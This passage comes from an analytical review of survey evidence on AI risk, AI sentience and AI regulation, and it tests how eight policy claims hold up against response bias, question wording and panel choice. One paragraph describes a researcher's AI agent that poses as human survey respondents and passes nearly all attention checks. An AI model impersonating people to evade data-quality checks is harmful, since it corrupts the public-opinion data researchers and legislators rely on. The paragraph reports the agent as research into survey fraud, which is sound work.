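The London data give a way to check how much the 3% depends on who responded. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or the related problem of aligning AI with human goals, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. Even if the survey reached far too few of the first group, correcting for that could hardly raise the overall figure above 5%. The true figure could be higher only if researchers with these worries were less likely to respond for some reason other than their view of AGI.

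Small surveys of specialists are also vulnerable to nonresponse bias, and they provide less data for checking it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had a 10% response rate among the 1,090 AI safety researchers and other AI professionals contacted. With only 111 respondents, its overall averages depend heavily on how many people from each group replied.

### When people leave between surveys

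Dropout can create an apparent trend even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical panel of 1,000 people, 400 are worried about AI. A year later, 90% of the worried members answer again, but only 70% of the others do. The second survey has 360 worried people and 420 others, so the worried share rises from 40% to 46%.

Comparing only people who answered both times removes this illusion, because 46% of those who stayed were already worried at the start. That gives the correct change for the people who stayed, but those who left may have changed differently. The Annenberg panel kept 93% of its members over four months, so dropout could distort its results by at most 7 points. Longer projects need the same check, including the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which now asks members to update forecasts from earlier rounds. A shift in the median between rounds is hard to interpret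 unless the same experts answered both. AIMS avoids dropout by drawing a new sample for each wave, so it can't show whether individuals have changed their views.

People can also stay in a study but stop trying. The XPT had 169 forecasters and covered 59 questions over about five months. One participant recalled that only about a third of their team joined the discussions. Someone who has stopped reading arguments won't change their forecast. If the final results include many such people, low effort could partly explain why experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other.

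The way the tournament recruited experts may have widened the gap between those two groups. 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common.

A study at Harvard University in March 2026 had both attrition and a much stronger kind of self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a talk by Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster was 70%.

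About 180 people attended the talk. Of these, 129 answered the survey before it and 113 answered the survey after it. Forty people answered only the first survey and 24 only the second. The published results describe the 89 people who could be matched across both surveys, about half of the audience.

Among the 89, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. If the 40 who answered only beforehand didn't change their minds at all, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be

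6.4 × 89 / 129 ≈ 4.4 points

Those 40 people would have had to lower their estimates by an average of 14 points to cancel the rise. That would be surprising, since only 6 of the 89 lowered theirs. Attrition probably exaggerated the effect of the talk only slightly, if at all.

The jump in the median from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, and the medians are the midpoints of 40–60% and 60–80%. Fifty-four of the 89 chose the same range both times. It took only a few people choosing a higher range to move the median into the next one.

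The audience's self-selection matters far more. Even before the talk, the median was 50%, ten times the median for AI researchers in ESPAI. Respondents were told to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers, but people who spend an evening at a talk with that title aren't representative of any wider group. The study had no comparison group, so social pressure and the effect of being asked twice could also explain some of the rise. The study is modest evidence that such talks can change minds in an interested audience, but it doesn't show what the public thinks.

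### Online panels, students and the general public

Most surveys of the public on AI minds use opt-in panels, and the choice of panel can change the answers. For the 2024 AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 1,099 US adults recruited through Ipsos and other panels and to 1,510 recruited through the "Representative Sample" option on Prolific, a platform popular with academics. The two samples' answers differed by more than chance would explain on 82% of the questions.

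| Question or measure | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Believes sentient AIs already exist | 17% | 11% |
| Believes they don't | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Supports banning the development of sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Average rating of AI's mental capacities, 0 to 100 | 45.6 | 40.6 |

Prolific users also expressed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat. They were more liberal, less religious and much more familiar with AI, but demographics and experience with AI together accounted for only 4% of the gap in moral concern.

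For mental capacities, adjusting for these traits made the gap wider. People with more exposure to AI tended to rate its capacities higher, and Prolific users had more exposure. Based on these traits alone, Prolific users should have given ratings about 2 points higher than the Ipsos sample, but their ratings were 5 points lower, which leaves about 7 points unexplained. Researchers therefore can't correct a Prolific sample by weighting it for the usual characteristics.

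Switching panels could also create a false trend. About 20% of AIMS respondents said in 2023 that some AI was sentient. In 2024, the figure was 17% among respondents from the survey's usual source and 11% among those from Prolific. If the team had switched to Prolific that year, it might have reported that belief in AI sentience had fallen by almost half.

The comparison can't show which sample is more accurate. The Ipsos sample matches the census on more characteristics, but it too consists largely of people who signed up for surveys. A random sample would be a better benchmark. Pew Research Center recruits its panel by random selection, and 5,410 of the 5,961 members it contacted for an August 2024 survey responded (91%). This rate overstates participation because it leaves out people who declined to join the panel or later left. Pew can still compare its panel with census data, which isn't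 possible for surveys of AI researchers because no census of them exists.

Experiments on Prolific are less vulnerable to sampling bias than polls. If researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of an AI, a sample that is generally sceptical about AI minds can still give the right difference between the groups. But the result will be misleading if the descriptions affect people who know AI well differently from other people. Pauketat and colleagues give the example of an advocacy message that persuades Prolific users but leaves the wider public less convinced.

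Students can differ from the public even more. Kestin and Soares cite two surveys on the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed, while in 2024 only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The margin of error on the difference is about 6.5 points, so the 30-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

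Youth doesn't explain the gap either, because adults under 30 were more worried than older adults in YouGov's April 2023 poll. Harvard students may be unusual in their education or their familiarity with AI, and a survey run by a student association attracts a particular kind of respondent. Opinions may also have shifted between the two surveys. One university can't establish how students in general compare with the public, but the gap is large enough to make student samples unsuitable for estimating public opinion on AI risk. The 2026 Harvard audience provides little evidence about undergraduates, since they made up only four of its 89 matched members.

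### Careless, bogus and AI-written answers

Some people on opt-in panels answer without reading the questions, and others invent answers to finish quickly or qualify for payment. In a test published in 2024, Pew asked members of opt-in panels whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. Almost nobody has such a licence, so these respondents were apparently answering yes regardless of the question.

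That habit could greatly inflate belief in AI minds. If 12% of young respondents say yes to everything and 10% of the others sincerely believe that some AI is sentient, a survey will find

12% + 0.88 × 10% ≈ 21%

Attention checks catch only some unreliable answers, because a person who reads the questions but lies will pass. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 12 of 838 members of the public failed an attention check.

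Careless answers probably don't explain the difference between Ipsos and Prolific, though. If the Ipsos sample were the Prolific sample plus some people clicking at random among yes, no and not sure, the share answering "not sure" would lie between Prolific's 25% and the 33% expected from random clicking. It was 38%. Careless people may prefer "not sure", but that wouldn't explain the higher yes share.

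In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that takes online surveys while playing a person of a given age, education and political outlook. It remembered its earlier answers and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Researchers have long treated consistent, attentive answers as evidence of a real respondent, but Westwood's agent shows that AI can produce them too. High reliability on a scale doesn't rule out AI respondents, because an AI that keeps to one character may answer more consistently than people do.

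How far AI-written responses could distort the results depends on how common they are. If a is the share of responses written by AI and s is the share of all responses saying yes, the share of human respondents who said yes lies between (s − a) / (1 − a) and s / (1 − a). If 17% of all responses say yes and AI wrote 5% of all responses, the human share could be anywhere from about 13% to 18%. Surveys about AI have an extra problem, since the way an AI was trained to talk about machine consciousness could be counted as public opinion.

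Panel companies use identity checks and software that looks for pasted text or automated behaviour. Identity checks can stop one person from running many fake accounts, but a real member can still hand the questionnaire to an AI agent. Inviting people by post from a random list of addresses makes mass fraud harder, because people can't sign themselves up. ESPAI has similar protection, since it sends each invitation to a named author. A busy researcher could still let an AI answer and collect the $50, and a longer questionnaire or a larger reward would make that more tempting.

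## Which results cited in policy debates hold up

In January 2026 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best human brains. Lord Strasburger said that in a 2022 survey of AI researchers "a majority assigned at least a 10% chance" to such an AI causing an outcome as bad as human extinction (Hansard, the official record, 2026). Seven other survey results have entered the AI policy debate through campaigners, journalists and the researchers who ran the surveys.

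Officials sometimes avoid survey figures. The House of Lords Library's briefing for a debate on AI safety three weeks earlier gave no percentages for the risk of losing control of AI. It reported that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI that actively undermines human control will become a significant risk. That is safe to say, but a legislator can't tell from it whether one expert in a hundred is worried or half of them.

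### Four tests

1. Wording: the result stays roughly the same when the question or its answer options change.
2. Sample: no plausible bias in who answered would reverse the result.
3. Measure: the question captures the belief or preference that the claim is about.
4. Strength: the claim goes no further than the question did.

A claim holds if it passes all four, and holds in a weaker form if only a more limited version would pass. It does not hold as stated if the surveys contradict its main point or can't establish it, even if they support some other claim.

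### What AI researchers believe

Lord Strasburger's figure matches ESPAI. In 2022, 48% of the researchers who answered its question on long-run outcomes gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. On another question, about human inability to control advanced AI, the median answer was 10%, so at least half of respondents gave 10% or more. But only 162 people answered that question, so the margin of error on that share is about 8 points. In the larger 2023 survey, which came out two years before the debate, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more on the control question, and between 38% and 47% did so on the others.

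The speech was about losing control of AI, so the question on loss of control fits it best. About half of those who answered that question gave a probability of at least 10% in both years, which doesn't support the claim that "a majority" of AI researchers did. A weaker claim holds up. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers who answered in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome.

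Even the weaker form describes only the respondents, who may not represent the whole field. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, the share across the field would be 29% rather than 38%. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face complained to Scientific American that ESPAI doesn't recruit from FAccT and AIES, two leading conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers there may worry more about present harms than about extinction, but that is a guess until someone asks them the same questions.

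Lord Strasburger's argument doesn't need a majority, because he added that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. ESPAI's medians are all well above 1%, but the superforecasters in the XPT gave a median of 0.38% for extinction by AI, and nobody has tested whether ESPAI's medians would hold if respondents gave odds instead of percentages. He also mentioned reviews that put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 5% to 20%. The low end matches ESPAI's usual median, and the high end is twice its highest median. Both XPT groups' estimates fall outside that range, though they covered only extinction.

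Lord Strasburger cited the survey as evidence of how likely these scenarios are, but a survey can only measure how likely researchers think they are. Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and he wanted funding for research that would assess each risk and benefit. Until such research exists, a government may reasonably treat expert opinion as a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't use the percentages as it would a measured accident rate.

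Another 10% figure is easy to confuse with this one. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

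1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or 85%. If they could only happen together, it would be 10%. Either way, a $100 billion loss is a very different thing from extinction, and a speaker who quotes "10%" has to say what it is a chance of.

Survey results also get stretched to suggest that researchers aren't worried about AI risk. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* has a full title that ends "Our survey suggests not". That answer is based on an open question about what worries researchers most, to which only 3% answered existential risk. The claim does not hold as stated, because people can worry about existential risk without it being their greatest worry. The survey supports the narrower claim that few AI researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry.

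The team could reply that an open question is fairer, because ESPAI brings up extinction and then asks people to estimate its probability. That is a good reason to prefer the London survey for learning researchers' priorities, which matter to a government dividing up a research budget. But to find out whether researchers are concerned at all, the team would have needed to ask them to rate their concern.

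### Fear, slowdown and safety rules

In September 2026 the progressive news site Common Dreams covered Politico's poll on AI and human survival under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. In the article's summary, Senator Chris Van Hollen calls for the country to "pump the brakes" until there are rules on AI. The 63% had rated the size of a risk, not their own fear, and 26 of the 63 points came from people who called the risk moderate.

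The best evidence for the headline comes from a different poll, by Quinnipiac, which did ask about concern and found 73%. But not every wording produces a majority. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 52% were concerned that AI might bring humanity to an end. YouGov asked a very similar question that spring and found 46%, or 53% without the people who took neither side, so the choice of denominator can determine whether there is a majority. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that most Americans in September 2026 saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity when a pollster asked them to rate it.

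The claim that Americans want AI slowed down holds up much better. In a post for policymakers, Sentience Institute called the polling "clear evidence" of public support for slowing AI. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% said AI development was too fast, 30% said the pace was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. Among people with an opinion, 60% said it was too fast (49 / 81.5). The AI Policy Institute found that 72% wanted to slow down with both a short question and a more detailed one, although the share who wanted to speed up was 8% with the short question and 15% with the detailed one.

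Later polls by Pew, YouGov and AP-NORC found that 63% to 71% of respondents said AI was moving too fast, and AP-NORC used a probability sample. The claim passes all four tests, so it holds up. It doesn't show how much slower people want development to be, or what they would give up to slow it.

Support for a specific bill is harder to establish. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (10 September 2026), whose full headline also mentions a ban on superintelligence, reports a Data for Progress poll of likely voters. The poll combined that ban and a pause until guardrails exist in one proposal, so respondents who wanted only one had to accept or reject both.

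Common Dreams also described the result as consistent with surveys in which voters object to AI data centers near them. Those surveys are weak evidence that voters want a ban on superintelligence, because someone can oppose a data center over its noise or its effect on electricity bills without having a view on how capable AI should become.

AIMS supports the claim better. It asked about similar measures separately in 2023 and found 69% in favour of a six-month pause and 63% in favour of banning AI that is generally smarter than humans. But when Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, 30% chose to stop and 47% chose to slow down. The claim therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that about two-thirds of likely voters agree with a pause and with a ban on superintelligence when a poll offers them nothing milder.

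The legislation may also go beyond what the poll asked about. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that lawmakers presented a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Support for a pause and a ban isn't evidence of support for a new department, and people who accept a ban until safety improves may not want a permanent ban.

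An earlier campaign concerned Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a Californian proposal to make companies test advanced AI for safety and to hold them liable for some catastrophic harms. Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) claimed "broad and overwhelming support". The figures came from AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024):

| Californian voters | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
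|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Democrats | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Independents | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Republicans | 44% | 33% | 23% |

The question was fairer than many that advocates write. Respondents read both supporters' warnings about cyber attacks and biological weapons and critics' worry that such laws would hurt small and open-source developers most. But under the proposed rule, companies would be liable only if they hadn't taken "appropriate precautions". That condition makes the rule hard to oppose and doesn't specify what counts as appropriate.

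It is reasonable to call support for the bill "broad", since supporters outnumbered opponents in every group, but not "overwhelming", because two in five voters didn't support it. Among voters with an opinion, 59 / 79, or 75%, were in favour. A campaigner could fairly publish that figure if they said it excludes undecided voters, but those voters matter when a bill is under attack, since opponents may persuade them.

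The weaker claim is that 59% of Californian voters supported the bill after reading arguments from both sides. The more general claim, that most Americans want safety rules even if the rules slow AI down, has stronger support. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards even after mentioning the slowdown.

### Banning sentient AI and giving it rights

The Sentience Institute's post for policymakers also covers sentient AI. The table lists the post's main results on bans and restrictions alongside AIMS results on how people should treat AIs. All are from 2023.

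| Policy or principle (paraphrase) | Support |
|---|---|
| Global ban on developing robot-human hybrids | 72% |
| Global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans | 71% |
| Government regulation that slows AI development | 71% |
| Ban on developing sentient AI | 69% |
| Global ban on data centers large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | 64% |
| Ban on AI that is generally smarter than humans | 63% |
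| No unnecessary suffering for language models, if they become able to suffer | 68% |
| Campaigns against the exploitation of AIs | 53% |
| Welfare standards for AIs | 43% |
| Legal rights for sentient AI | 38% |

At first sight, a public in which 69% would ban sentient AI and 38% would give it legal rights seems to contradict itself. If both figures describe the same population, the share who support both must be at least

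69% + 38% − 100% = 7%

and can be at most 38%. So the contradiction, if it is one, might involve only one person in 14.

Even the 7% is uncertain, because it depends on the 69% figure for a ban. That figure comes from the supplement, which asked a separate sample about AI safety. In the main 2023 wave, Pauketat and colleagues report 62% support for a ban. If 62% support a ban and 38% support rights, it is possible that nobody supports both. Chance alone doesn't easily explain the 7-point gap between the two figures for a ban. People answering a questionnaire about the dangers of AI may have been more willing to ban it, or the exact wording may have mattered.

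Agreement bias, the habit of agreeing with almost any statement, could produce a small overlap too. AIMS provides a way to estimate it, because 71% supported regulation that slows AI but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. Suppose that a share a of people agree with both versions and that, among everyone else, a share t truly supports the regulation:

a + (1 − a)t = 0.71

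a + (1 − a)(1 − t) = 0.37

Adding the equations gives 1 + a = 1.08, so a is 8% and t is about 68%. The habit of agreeing could be more common than this, because people who reject both versions would partly hide it. If the same 8% agreed with both a ban and legal rights, support among everyone else would be 66% for the ban and 33% for rights. Those shares total 99%, so agreement bias alone could explain all the overlap that the original figures require.

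The actual overlap may be much larger, and supporting both the ban and rights needn't be a mistake. A person can oppose creating sentient AI and still want it treated well if it exists, just as someone might want to stop breeders from producing dogs that can barely breathe and also want the law to protect the dogs already born. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on creating artificial experience, because of the risk of new forms of suffering. For someone with his concern, the ban and the protections are both ways to prevent suffering.

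Other supporters of a ban probably have different motives. Sentience Institute suggests that people may want sentience to remain distinctively human, fear losing control, or prefer things as they are. Support for all five bans in the table is between 63% and 72%, which could reflect a general wariness of advanced AI more than a judgment on each technology. The team raises this possibility and says that policy directives on human-AI integration should wait for more research. It left "AI-enhanced humans" undefined, so someone who read the question strictly could have included people with AI-powered hearing aids.

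These results could reflect a coherent view, held by an unknown number of people, combined with some agreement bias, so they don't show that the public is inconsistent. The AIMS data are public, so anyone can count how many people in one wave supported both a ban and legal rights. Finding out why would require a follow-up question.

The claim that most Americans would ban sentient AI is well supported. In the AIMS survey, support for a ban was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The lowest 2024 figure was 57%, from the Prolific sample. If 8% of those respondents agreed regardless of what the statement said, excluding them would reduce it to (57 − 8) / 92, or 53%.

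Some doubt remains because these AIMS percentages leave out people with no opinion. If more than 24% of the main 2024 sample had none, supporters would be a minority of all adults. For the Prolific sample, the threshold is 12%. Few people can have thought about the proposal, and support for a ban might be lower if the question listed some benefit of sentient AI. The claim holds in a weaker form, that most US adults with an opinion agree with a ban on developing sentient AI when a survey proposes one.

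In the lower half of the table, support for protecting AIs falls from 68% for avoiding unnecessary suffering to 43% for welfare standards and 38% for legal rights. Most people agree that unnecessary suffering should be avoided if AIs can suffer, but a legislator couldn't cite that as majority support for a law. Support for regulation also doesn't imply confidence in the regulator, since AIMS respondents trusted the government less than they trusted AI companies, engineers or the algorithms.

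### The five-year forecasts

According to the same post for policymakers, the median US adult in 2023 expected AGI in two years, and human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Sentience Institute concluded that policymakers should expect more support for AI legislation if people expect such systems so soon. Writing for a general audience, it also reported a median of five years for sentient AI, under the statement "People expect AI to come very soon."

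The question on sentient AI began "If you had to guess, how many years from now", and then asked when AIs will be sentient. It takes for granted that they will be. A person who thinks this impossible has to object to the question or name a year she doesn't believe in. In the main 2024 sample, 25% said that sentient AI wasn't possible and 40% weren't sure. If the 2023 median left out a similar quarter of the public, the share of all adults who expected sentient AI within five years was about

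0.5 × 75% ≈ 38%

That is a minority, and it includes people who guessed only because they were told to. When Noemi Dreksler's team asked about subjective experience in AI and let people express doubt through probabilities, the public's median date for a 50% chance of it was 2050.

Dates for the other systems have a different weakness, because the survey did not define the terms. Respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although many researchers use the two terms almost interchangeably. In Sentience Institute's own comparison, Metaculus forecasters in late 2023 expected AGI in August 2032 under one definition but in 2026 under weaker ones. A respondent who thought of AGI as a better ChatGPT could reasonably say it was two years away.

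Among US adults who named a date in the 2023 survey, half expected human-level AI, superintelligence and sentient AI within about five years, whatever they understood by those terms. The claim that the public expects these systems within five years is broader than this result supports.

Sentience Institute can reasonably reply that it presented the undefined questions as a way to record the public's own understanding, which voters act on when they judge a bill. The public's 2028 date for human-level AI may also prove more accurate than ESPAI's 2047. But accuracy wouldn't make 2028 the view of most adults, and the post offers no evidence that people with shorter forecasts are more likely to support legislation. The team could check this in its own data by comparing support for a pause among people who gave early and late dates.

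### The eight verdicts

| Claim and who used it | Verdict | What the surveys support |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction (Lord Strasburger) | Holds in weaker form | 38% to 51% of those who answered in 2023 did, depending on the question |
| AI researchers aren't concerned about the existential threat of AI (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation) | Does not hold as stated | Few name it as their greatest worry |
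| 63% of Americans fear AI could end humanity (Common Dreams) | Holds in weaker form | 63% saw at least a moderate risk when asked to rate it |
| The US public supports slowing AI (Sentience Institute) | Holds | Most say AI is moving too fast, across several pollsters and wordings |
| 68% of US voters back a pause and a ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams) | Holds in weaker form | About two-thirds of likely voters agree when offered nothing milder |
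| SB 1047 had "broad and overwhelming support" (Future of Life Institute) | Holds in weaker form | 59% of Californian voters were in favour after reading both sides |
| Most Americans would ban sentient AI (Sentience Institute) | Holds in weaker form | Most of those with an opinion agree when a survey proposes a ban |
| The public expects human-level AI, superintelligence and sentient AI within five years (Sentience Institute) | Does not hold as stated | Half of those who named a date in 2023 did, mostly without definitions |
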